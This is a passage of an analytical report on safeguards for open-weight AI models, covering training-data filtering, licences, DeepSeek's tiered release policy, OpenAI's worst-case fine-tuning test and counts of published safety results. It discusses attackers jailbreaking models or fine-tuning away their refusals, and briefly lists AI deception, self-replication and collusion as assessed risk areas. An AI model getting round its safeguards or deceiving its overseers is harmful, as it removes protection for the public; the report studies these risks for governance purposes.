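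The filtering's benefit to public safety also depends on what other models people can download. Tencent (2026) released Hy4 preview, an earlier version with the same number of parameters, on 28 August. That same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the best open model in cyber capabilities by Epoch AI's October estimate. An attacker who finds Hy4 unhelpful can use GLM-5.3 instead, so the filtering reduces the marginal risk of releasing Hy4 but not the capabilities attackers already have. The filtering will be more valuable if Tencent continues it in later models that would otherwise surpass other open models.

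### Moonshot and Alibaba

Moonshot had similarly limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October, according to a single sentence in Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). Techkoll, citing the South China Morning Post, names the model as Kimi K3.1 Pro and describes Tencent as following Moonshot.

Neither account describes Moonshot's method, but K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3, so it inherits whatever K3 learned about hacking from its pretraining text. Moonshot could have left offensive material out of the later training, taught the model to refuse, or tried to make it unlearn the ability. The strong results in *Deep Ignorance* come from filtering at the start of pretraining and don't carry over to any of these methods. K3 has been available for download since July, without the new limits.

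Alibaba's plans are vaguer still. 观察者网 reported on 4 December that Alibaba and Tencent had both recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models, to ease the risks of releasing weights. The article gives no details of what Alibaba will do or which models the measures will cover, so the announcement is a statement of intent until Alibaba describes a method or publishes tests.

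According to Techkoll, the South China Morning Post links these moves to a series of hacking incidents involving US and Chinese companies, and asks whether Chinese developers can reduce cyber risks without losing their competitive edge. Yao argues for a mix of open and closed models, which he says lets more people use the technology for defence. He thinks attack and defence are harder to separate in biology than in cybersecurity, and urges the whole industry to move carefully. Tencent gains customers and influence from its open models, so Yao has an interest in this position.

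### What US developers do

OpenAI filtered the training data of an open-weight model more than a year before Tencent announced its own limits. According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, the company used filters first built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining text. OpenAI focused on biology, where the experimental evidence for filtering language models is strongest. Tencent focused on hacking, a skill that may come largely from ordinary programming. OpenAI also tested a worst case by fine-tuning gpt-oss as a capable attacker might.

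Google and Meta describe their filtering in more general terms. The 2025 model card for Gemma 3 lists filters for child sexual abuse material and certain personal data, along with wider screening for quality and safety. Meta reported that it filtered data before training Llama 4 and did safety training afterwards. It also offers separate models, such as Llama Guard, that inspect requests and answers. A business can download Llama Guard and run it alongside Llama to replace some of the protection that a hosted service would have provided, but a malicious user can leave it out.

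Data filtering does not cleanly separate US developers from Chinese ones. Developers in both countries have filtered their data, and in each country the public descriptions of that filtering range from fairly specific, as with OpenAI and Tencent, to very general.

### Licences and use policies

The legal terms differ more clearly, though as much between companies as between countries. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, written for ordinary software, let people use, change and redistribute a model for nearly any purpose. Hy4, gpt-oss and most of DeepSeek's recent flagship models use one of the two. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, which includes an acceptable-use policy listing what users may not do with the model. Google's Gemma models have had a separate policy of this kind.

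*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how common these arrangements are. It examines the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026 and their model cards, the pages where developers describe their models.

| Legal terms | Share of the 500 models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence with no list of forbidden uses | 61.4% | Apache 2.0, MIT |
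| Custom licence that includes forbidden uses | 17.8% | Llama, some DeepSeek models |
| Separate use policy that the model card mentions | 3.4% | Gemma |
| Other licences | 2.4% | Modified MIT |
| No explicit licence | 15.0% | – |

Only 21.2% of the models in Chae and colleagues' sample came with a visible list of forbidden uses. Their count excludes Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of the sample, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. DeepSeek has attached use restrictions to some of its models, but it released R1 and several later flagships under the MIT licence, which has none.

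Model cards are a weak source of safety information. Nearly all the models had one, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content, but much of it was general warnings with no account of how the developer had tested the model or when its safeguards failed. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety-related terms than Qwen's, while those for gpt-oss and DeepSeek models varied widely. Counting terms is a crude method, since a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a single test. Download counts barely predicted how thorough a card was, so popularity does not seem to push developers towards better documentation.

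Chae and colleagues also found that model cards rarely explain how other models influenced the released model. A developer may train its model on another model's output, as Thinking Machines Lab did when it used text from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. If the card omits this, a business building on the model cannot tell whether its refusal behavior comes from its own developer or from another model.

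### Why a forbidden use is hard to police

A developer can forbid the use of its model for cyberattacks, but if a criminal group downloads the weights, the developer cannot monitor the group's copy or switch it off. The developer could sue if investigators traced an attack to the model, but Chae and colleagues explain that it would face several legal obstacles.

It would first have to show that the group had agreed to the policy. A list of forbidden uses works more like a contract and generally needs the user's consent, whereas an open-source licence grants permission under copyright law and takes effect without it. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, and a policy missing from the model card is even harder to enforce.

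The licence may also contradict the policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting what the material is used for, and it lists all the conditions for passing the material on. Chae and colleagues read this as leaving no room for a developer to add restrictions in a separate document. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source software rules out discrimination between fields of use, so the same is true of every licence that meets it. A developer that wants a binding ban on weapons work must therefore give up standard open-source licences, which attract businesses because their legal terms are familiar.

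Courts may decide that a model's weights have no copyright to license, because copyright protects what human authors create and an algorithm produces the weights. It is also unclear how far the license terms apply when someone fine-tunes a model or trains a new one on its output.

Chae and colleagues propose standard use policies, licences written specifically for open-weight models, and a safety card that records a model's origins, safety training and test results. Better licences would probably have most effect on companies with something to lose, such as a cloud provider that sells access to an open model, because the developer can identify and sue them. Someone planning a catastrophic attack is already prepared to break criminal law, so they have little reason to fear breaching a licence.

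## Rules for deciding when to withhold the weights

Attackers can train away a model's refusals and ignore its licence, so the only dependable way to keep a dangerous model from them is to withhold its weights. A release gate is a written rule that a model must satisfy before its developer publishes the weights. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding whether to publish. One company could publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous.

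Some rules rely on a red line, a level of danger that a released model must not reach. A developer might decide, for example, never to publish a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. This threshold stays the same whatever other companies do. Other rules rely on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already download or find. If Hugging Face already hosts a model that can guide the novice, releasing a second one adds little marginal risk but still crosses the red line.

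Marginal risk is often easier to assess than whether a model crosses a red line. To assess marginal risk, the developer runs the same tests on its own model and its competitors' models, then compares the scores. To apply a red line, it also has to judge what a score means outside the test, for instance how many virology questions a model must answer correctly before it makes a deliberate outbreak more likely.

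### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek uses both methods in the 12-page policy summary it put online on 3 December 2026. Its staff first test a model in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For chemical and biological weapons, they ask whether the model makes any stage easier, from design and acquisition to release. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large populations or influential decision-makers, 观察者网 reports.

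In each area, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. That distinction matters most for loss of control, where the danger may come from the model's own behaviour. A low tendency to cause harm is less reassuring about misuse, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model to change that tendency.

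DeepSeek then compares the results with those of the strongest open-weight models and those of the frontier models that other companies offer only through services they control. Based on this comparison, it assigns the model to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
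| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier group | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, testing without service-level safeguards, consideration of a phased release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier group | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

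DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode. A model with mediocre overall scores could therefore be L1 in biology and L3 in cyberattacks. The L3 condition would then hold up the whole release, because the weights can't be split by risk area. For now, the L3 condition might seldom apply. Epoch AI estimated in October that even the best open model still trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities, which would make it L2 in that area.

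Press accounts differ on when DeepSeek requires testing without service-level safeguards. 智东西 lists it among the conditions for L2, while 刘 and TechNode report that it applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish. The broader requirement makes more sense, because people who download an L1 model don't get DeepSeek's filters either.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises protections that still work after release, which in practice means safeguards built into the weights. According to 智东西, the policy also provides for licences and terms of use that cover all the listed harms. DeepSeek's usual MIT licence has no such terms, so the company would have to change the licence or add a separate policy, with the legal weaknesses that Chae and colleagues describe.

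DeepSeek next writes an estimate of the risk. It records how severe each harm would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the release adds to the risk, both on its own (marginal contribution) and together with other releases (cumulative contribution). If the company finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead. It can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

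The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, including a chair and two vice-chairs. It can invite outside experts, Yicai reports. The policy also requires the teams that test models to be independent of the teams that release them, according to ChinaTechNews. This separation is useful, but the people who make the final decision still work for a company that gains users and reputation from publishing its models.

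The policy has no fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement to decide where a red line falls and how large the safety margin must be. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing the margin analysis for an L3 model. The model card must confirm that DeepSeek carried out the assessment, summarise the results and give the reasons for release. Outsiders would learn that the committee found the margin sufficient, but might not learn how large it was or how it was calculated.

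### The missing file

观察者网 published screenshots of DeepSeek's transparency page from 3 and 4 December to show that the company had taken the document down by the 4th. Press coverage up to 5 December contained no explanation from DeepSeek and no sign that the document had been restored.

Some developers had taken the document to mean that DeepSeek would stop publishing weights, even though DeepSeek opened it by stating that it remained committed to publishing them. DeepSeek may have removed the document because of that reaction or because it had posted an unfinished text by mistake, and the public evidence fits either explanation. Until DeepSeek restores or replaces the policy, the text is good evidence of how the company has been thinking about release, but weak evidence of what it will do with its next flagship model.

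### Where DeepSeek's red lines come from

DeepSeek took its red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 at DeepSeek's request. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's analysis covers five types of red line across the four risk areas and defines each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

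The three dimensions matter because the same ability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Suppose a model can find exploitable flaws in the software that runs water treatment plants. The enabling capability is the same whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. On a hosted service, the deployment environment includes filters and account checks, which may shut out the most dangerous users. Publishing the weights removes those protections and adds criminal groups and hostile states to the possible sources of threat. A model can therefore stay within a red line as a service but cross it as a download, which is a good reason for DeepSeek's separate approvals.

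Version 1.0 already had the same three dimensions. The laboratory's technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied that version to seven areas of risk, including cyber offence, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. The report used red lines for intolerable levels of risk and added "yellow lines" as early warnings, which give a developer time to act before a model reaches a red line. DeepSeek's L2 similarly prompts closer examination, but competitors can move its boundary by publishing a better model.

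### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI faced the same decision in 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. It postponed the release that summer, citing safety concerns. Before releasing the model in August, its researchers ran a worst-case fine-tuning test to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the experiment.

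The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web while it worked on them. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a programming environment on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered models with closed and open-weight models.

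OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the test, which correspond closely to the two kinds of threshold. The first is whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires strong safeguards before deployment. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area, even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods. The fine-tuned models also performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below High.

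The other question was about marginal risk, or whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. On most of the biology tests, OpenAI found another open-weight model that scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add marginally to open models' biological capabilities but would not substantially advance the frontier.

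Zhang (2026), in the Tsinghua University master's paper *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3 on a test of practical biological know-how and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 performed comparably, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. With gaps this small, the conclusion depends heavily on how far o3 was from the High threshold, because being slightly weaker than o3 gives little protection if o3 was near that threshold.

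OpenAI also asked outside experts, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to review the method. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. They checked the design of the test and the reporting of its results, but OpenAI still decided for itself whether to publish the weights.

The test's main strength is that it does not depend on safeguards in the weights. If a model stays below the danger level after determined experts have tried to make it dangerous, it matters less that users can remove its refusals. DeepSeek's test, as press accounts describe it, is easier to pass. It switches off the service's filters, which shows how the model behaves as released but not how dangerous someone could make it by fine-tuning.

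A worst-case test is only as reliable as its assumptions about the attacker. Zhang argues that developers often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify six of the attacker's attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI's researchers had more technical skill than most criminals, but they lacked the years an attacker would have to work with the published weights, and the training methods and software tools that others would develop in that time. A test from August 2025 therefore becomes a less reliable guide to the same model's risk as time passes.

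### What US companies' frameworks imply for weights

OpenAI ran the test under its Preparedness Framework, which is a frontier safety policy. The first such policy dates from 2023, and the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and developers in May 2024, helped make them standard among leading companies. Zhang describes these policies as nested if-then commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company must apply certain safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy, none of them Chinese. The list includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, but only Meta's policy directly addresses whether to release a model. For the other three, readers have to infer the rule on publishing weights from more general requirements.

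**OpenAI** requires robust safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability, under the April 2025 version of its framework. It could hardly meet that requirement for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards. High capability is therefore in effect the threshold for withholding weights, and OpenAI treated it that way when it asked whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach it. The framework lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change.

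**Google DeepMind** sets "critical capability levels" and pairs them with protections against theft of the weights, because anyone holding the weights could remove the safeguards and use the dangerous abilities. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights of a model at a critical level, since a downloader can do everything a thief can. Google's current practice of publishing the weaker Gemma models and keeping Gemini closed is consistent with this reasoning.

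Under the July 2025 version of its framework, **Meta** may release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards, must not release a high-risk model, and must stop developing a critical-risk one. A model is critical-risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the test depends partly on what else is available. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its framework. The framework did not commit the company to disclosing one.

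**Nvidia** rates a model's risk by its capabilities, its intended use and how independently it can act. If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, the company initially gives only essential staff access to the weights. This protects the weights while Nvidia decides what to do, but it does not specify what conditions a model must meet before its weights are published.

These documents change often. The dates for OpenAI and Meta come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which lists the versions in force in November 2025, and Zhang already cites a 2026 document from Meta on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of the frameworks, with a median of about 18%. It calculated that a company adopting every leading practice among its peers would reach 54%. DeepSeek's missing summary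 addressed publishing weights more directly than most of its US counterparts did, but a detailed rule has little effect if the developer withdraws it or applies it loosely.

### How a relative threshold drifts

An example with invented scores shows the weakness of comparing models with one another. Suppose a test measures how much a model would help a cyberattacker, on a scale from 0 to 100, and experts have set the red line at 75. DeepSeek has a finished but unpublished model, A, and later builds another, B.

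| Stage | Best open model | Closed frontier | DeepSeek's model | Tier | Position relative to the red line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 85 | A, with 70 | L2 | Below |
| 2 | 72 | 85 | A, with 70 | L1 | Below |
| 3 | 80 | 95 | B, with 78 | L1 | Above |

At stage 1, model A is better than any open model, so DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and obtain the committee's approval. When a rival publishes a model that scores 72, model A drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis or the approval, although its weights have not changed and it is as dangerous as before. By stage 3, further releases have raised the best open score to 80, so model B is also L1 even though it is past the red line.

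The L3 boundary moves in the same way. At stage 2, a model scoring 86 would match the closed frontier, and DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin before publishing it. At stage 3, the same score would make the model L2. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis, but the explicit margin requirement applies only to L3.

Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little. But together the releases raise the level available to attackers from 60 to 80, and comparing each one with the latest open model would never show the full increase. The red line can stop this drift because it stays at 75, but only if somebody checks releases against it, and DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. For model B, the remaining protections would be the ordinary safety assessment and the general rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk. The written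 estimate of cumulative contribution might alert the assessors, but requiring a red-line analysis at every tier would be more reliable.

A developer can also reduce the drift by fixing the date of the comparison. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines High capability in biology partly by how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. This is still a marginal measure, but competitors' new releases cannot shift the baseline, so small increases since 2021 are counted together.

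There is still a good case for judging a release by its marginal risk. Once the rival's stronger model is on thousands of hard drives, an attacker can use it even if model A is withheld, while hospitals and researchers lose any benefits model A would have brought them. A rule that ignores alternatives can therefore sacrifice those benefits for almost no safety. The argument is strongest when an existing model is at least as good at the dangerous task, as easy to adapt and as cheap to run.

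Those conditions are often not met. Two models with the same score may have different strengths, and a smaller one that runs on an ordinary computer makes the ability available to more people. Comparisons also require agreement on what attackers could do without the new model, and Zhang notes that this baseline is often difficult to establish. Most importantly, the defence does not apply to the developer that releases first. The rival that published the model scoring 72 raised the best open score by 12 points, and later releases cannot justify its decision.

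Red lines have a serious problem too, because developers may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed them. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Canadian research institute Mila, told the country's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang reports that in the same month Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

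This matters most for L3, where DeepSeek must find positive evidence of a safety margin. If Krueger is right, a strict committee would keep most L3 models closed, while a lenient one would approve them on evidence that cannot show the margin exists. The policy's wording allows either, and outsiders could not tell which had happened without the margin analysis.

### Degrees of access

DeepSeek's tiers determine how much checking a model needs, but the result is still that either anyone can download the weights or nobody can. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiers that determine who gets access. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a defined safety threshold but offered clear scientific benefits, only credentialed researchers could download it, after a verification process like UK Biobank's for medical data. Other researchers could experiment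 with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them a copy of the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

The scheme also moves part of the decision outside the company. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. Developers would have to show that a model is safe enough for its tier. They could do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links precise safety claims to evidence. DeepSeek, by contrast, chooses its own reference models, runs its own assessment and keeps the margin analysis internal.

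*Beyond the Binary* has no numerical thresholds either, so it leaves the hardest part, setting them, to the institutes. Their tests would have the limits that Krueger describes. But the paper's tiers depend on demonstrated safety, so a competitor's release would not by itself move a model into a more open tier.

Restricted downloads are the least secure part of the plan. Meta tried something similar in early 2023, when it offered the first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the weights publicly. A verified researcher's copy is as easy to duplicate as any other, and one leak amounts to an open release. Sandboxes avoid this because the weights stay on the developer's servers, but users lose the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

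## Safety results published at launch

Outsiders must rely on what a developer publishes about its tests to judge whether it follows its own rule for releasing weights. A developer may test a model and publish nothing about the results, or state that it ran tests without giving scores, as many model cards do. It may also publish the scores, either before it releases the weights or long afterwards.

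The timing of safety results matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer that gets a bad result after release can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. Once weights are published, a bad result can at most help defenders prepare.

Many models now have two launch dates, one for the hosted service and one for the weights. Tencent published its System Card for Hy4 with the weights, 16 days after the hosted service launched, so outsiders had no chance to examine the results before the weights became public.

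### A count of 857 Chinese releases

In *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, dated 8 October 2026, the California technology research firm SemiAnalysis counted published safety results for 857 models released by nine Chinese developers between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises Reuters' coverage, gives the main figures. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026), an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, adds details on timing and on what the tests covered.

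| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Safety result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Safety result, timing not given in press accounts | 6 | 0.7% |
| Not explained in press accounts | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The first three rows add up to the 31 releases (3.6%) that had a result at any time. For the 13 unexplained releases, developers may have mentioned safety but given no result for the specific model.

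A safety result counted if it was public and tied to a particular version of a model. It could concern harmful answers, attempts to get around safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A company's general assurance that it tests its models did not count, nor did a score for an earlier version.

This definition of safety is broad, and few of the results concern catastrophic risk. Of the nine launch-day documents from nearly six years of releases, SecurityLab reports that only three covered cyber or biological capabilities, and that the one for GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of them.

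When safety results came after launch, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. If a developer releases a flagship model's weights one to two weeks after the hosted launch, a safety result with the median delay would come four or five weeks after the weights.

The 3.6% figure covers closed models as well as open ones, so it is not a rate for open-weight releases. It also counts every size of a Qwen model separately, including small speech models that nobody would expect Alibaba to test for the ability to help make a pathogen. The count begins in 2021, two years before any company had a frontier safety policy. A count of flagship models released since 2024 would better show how Chinese developers treat their most dangerous models.

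Of all 857 releases, 96.4% have no published safety results. The share is slightly lower, at 93%, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. SecurityLab calls these models the most noticeable gap because so many lack results, and they are less well documented than their capabilities would warrant.

### Start-ups and large companies in China

Among the Chinese developers, which all work under the same national rules, the five start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) published safety results for 20 of their 317 releases, or 6.3%. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu published them for 11 of 540, or 2.0%.

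The start-ups are also generally more open with their flagship models, and their rate of safety disclosure is three times as high as the other group's. Their rate should be lower if open release went together with indifference to safety disclosure.

The comparison sorts companies rather than releases, so it cannot show whether the 20 results belong mostly to open or closed models. That would require a count that recorded whether each release was open or closed. The start-ups also differ from the large companies in other ways, such as having fewer products and depending more on their reputation among foreign developers.

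The counting rule could also account for much of the gap. If the large companies' 540 releases were 180 model families with three sizes each, and their 11 results all belonged to different families, their rate would be 6.1%, almost the same as the start-ups' rate. The start-ups' releases would need the same regrouping, which would raise their rate too, but probably by less if they publish fewer sizes of each model. In any case, the start-ups published nothing that met the rule for about 94% of their releases.

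### Three American model families

SemiAnalysis did not count American releases, so its study cannot show whether 3.6% is low by international standards. A small tally for this report applies the study's counting rule to three prominent American open-weight model families from 2025, using the documents their developers published at launch.

| Family and launch | Sizes | What the developer published | Result under the SemiAnalysis rule? | Scores on cyber or biological capabilities? |
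|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 3, March 2025 | 4 | Descriptions of safety tests without scores; measurements of memorised training text | Yes, on privacy | No |
| Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | 2 | Descriptions of tests for weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, without scores | No | No |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss, August 2025 | 2 | Scores for harmful requests, jailbreaks, and biological and cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes |

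Counting each size separately, as SemiAnalysis does, six of the eight models had a qualifying result at launch. Only two, both from OpenAI, had scores that bear on catastrophic risk. The other four are Gemma 3 models. In its technical report, Google measured how often they reproduce passages from their training data and found no personal information in those passages. This privacy result is specific enough to meet the rule, but it has nothing to do with weapons or cyberattacks.

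Google reported that Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards was low, and Meta reported that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. Neither company gave the scores behind its conclusion, so readers had to take both on trust, as they did with Tencent's launch post for Hy4.

The tally is too small and selective to give a rate for American developers. It leaves out Nvidia's Nemotron models and everything released in 2026, and it compares three well-known American families with a Chinese count that includes hundreds of minor models. A matched study would compare flagships released in the same months, such as gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and the large Qwen3 models. The tally does show that an American developer can publish open weights without scores on catastrophic risk, as Google and Meta both did.

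### Tests that developers keep to themselves

China Economic Review notes that the companies without published results could have tested their models privately, and DeepSeek apparently did. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, meaning the dangers of the most advanced AI, without publishing the results. The report is evidence that some testing took place, but it does not show how demanding the tests were or whether a bad result would have stopped a release.

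That same month, DeepSeek published a safety report on R1 in the supplementary material of a paper in *Nature*, about eight months after releasing the model's weights on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had tested R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. The company warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable.

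DeepSeek published no safety results when it released R1 in January. By the time it published a safety report in September, people had been downloading and adapting the model for eight months. The report dealt mainly with how R1 responds to harmful requests, rather than how much it could help an attacker who had removed its refusals, which OpenAI tried to measure for gpt-oss.

Independent testers, too, can fail to disclose how a particular model performed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has tested DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM models. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a post in the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, it reported most of the results without naming the models. A company may learn from CAICT how its model performed, but someone deciding whether to download that model cannot learn this from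 an anonymous result. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, such a result does not count, because nobody can match it to a release.

A lack of published safety results is stronger evidence that a model was not tested if developers usually publish the results they have. In a hypothetical group of 200 models, developers test 100 before release. If they publish results for only 10, then 90 of the 190 models without published results were tested. That is 47%, barely lower than the 50% for the whole group. If they publish results for 90, only 10 of the 110 models without published results were tested, or 9%.

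A lack of published results is therefore a warning sign when a company normally publishes them in detail, but it is close to uninformative about testing at a company that rarely publishes anything. Most of the Chinese developers in SemiAnalysis's count rarely publish anything, so although the 94.9% figure is strong evidence that they disclose little, it is only weak evidence that they test little.

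Poor disclosure is still a problem in itself, because without scores a hospital cannot compare two models before adopting one, and outside researchers cannot find mistakes in the developer's method. DeepSeek's withdrawn policy of December 2026 would have helped, because it required a summary of the assessment on the model card.

### Graded by outsiders

Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose. The 2025 edition assessed DeepSeek on its R1 model, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* explains each score. DeepSeek earned a point on two of the twelve indicators that range from the risks a developer considered to its thresholds for acting on them.

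| Indicator | DeepSeek's score |
|---|---|
| Lists the risks it considered | 1 |
| Publishes risk results at release | 0 |
| Lets others reproduce the risk tests | 0 |
| Names outside bodies that tested the model before release | 0 |
| Discloses contracted risk evaluators | 0 |
| Lists the safety measures applied in later training | 1 |
| Links those measures to specific risks | 0 |
| Shows how well they work | 0 |
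| Lets others reproduce that evidence | 0 |
| Describes protections against theft of the weights | 0 |
| Describes the stages of release | 0 |
| States its risk thresholds | 0 |

Developers can earn even the index's point for listing risks without including catastrophic ones such as bioweapons, although those would also count. DeepSeek's disclosure covers hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination.

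Some of the zeros need careful interpretation. Stanford CRFM writes that DeepSeek gave no information about risk evaluations, yet the same document cites the supplementary file of the *Nature* paper as a source on training data, and that file contains the safety report. The zero for risk results is still correct, because the indicator covers only results published with the release. Protection against theft matters little for a model that anyone may download, but DeepSeek could have earned that point by stating that it had no such measures. In a separate part of the index, DeepSeek received full credit for publishing R1's weights.

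A developer can publish both a model's weights and its risk results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) singles out IBM, a US company that publishes the weights of its Granite models, for including its numerical risk results in its transparency report instead of pointing readers to other documents.

Broader reviews also find weak disclosure in both countries. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities such as helping with biological or cyber terrorism. One reviewer warned that even these three companies' tests did not meet basic standards of risk assessment. The other four companies were Meta and xAI from the United States, and DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. The institute's next edition, *AI Safety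 Index Report* (2025), put Meta and xAI in the same lower tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web for a user, are no better documented. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of 30 agents, built mainly in the United States and China. Developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four of them.

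The latest grades do not correlate closely with openness either. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, which publishes its flagships; xAI, which keeps its newest models closed; and Mistral, a French company that has released both open and closed models. Meta, which had closed its flagship that April, rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, which is closed, ranked first overall, and OpenAI scored highest on risk assessment. The grades combine reviewers' judgements on six areas of safety, so a company's rank can change for reasons unrelated to its test results.

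## What outside tests of the released models found

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, so outsiders can fill some of the gaps in what developers publish. In the summer of 2026, the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking ability, refusals and resistance to attacks on AI agents, and Z.ai had reported no results on any of them.

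### Ability and compliance

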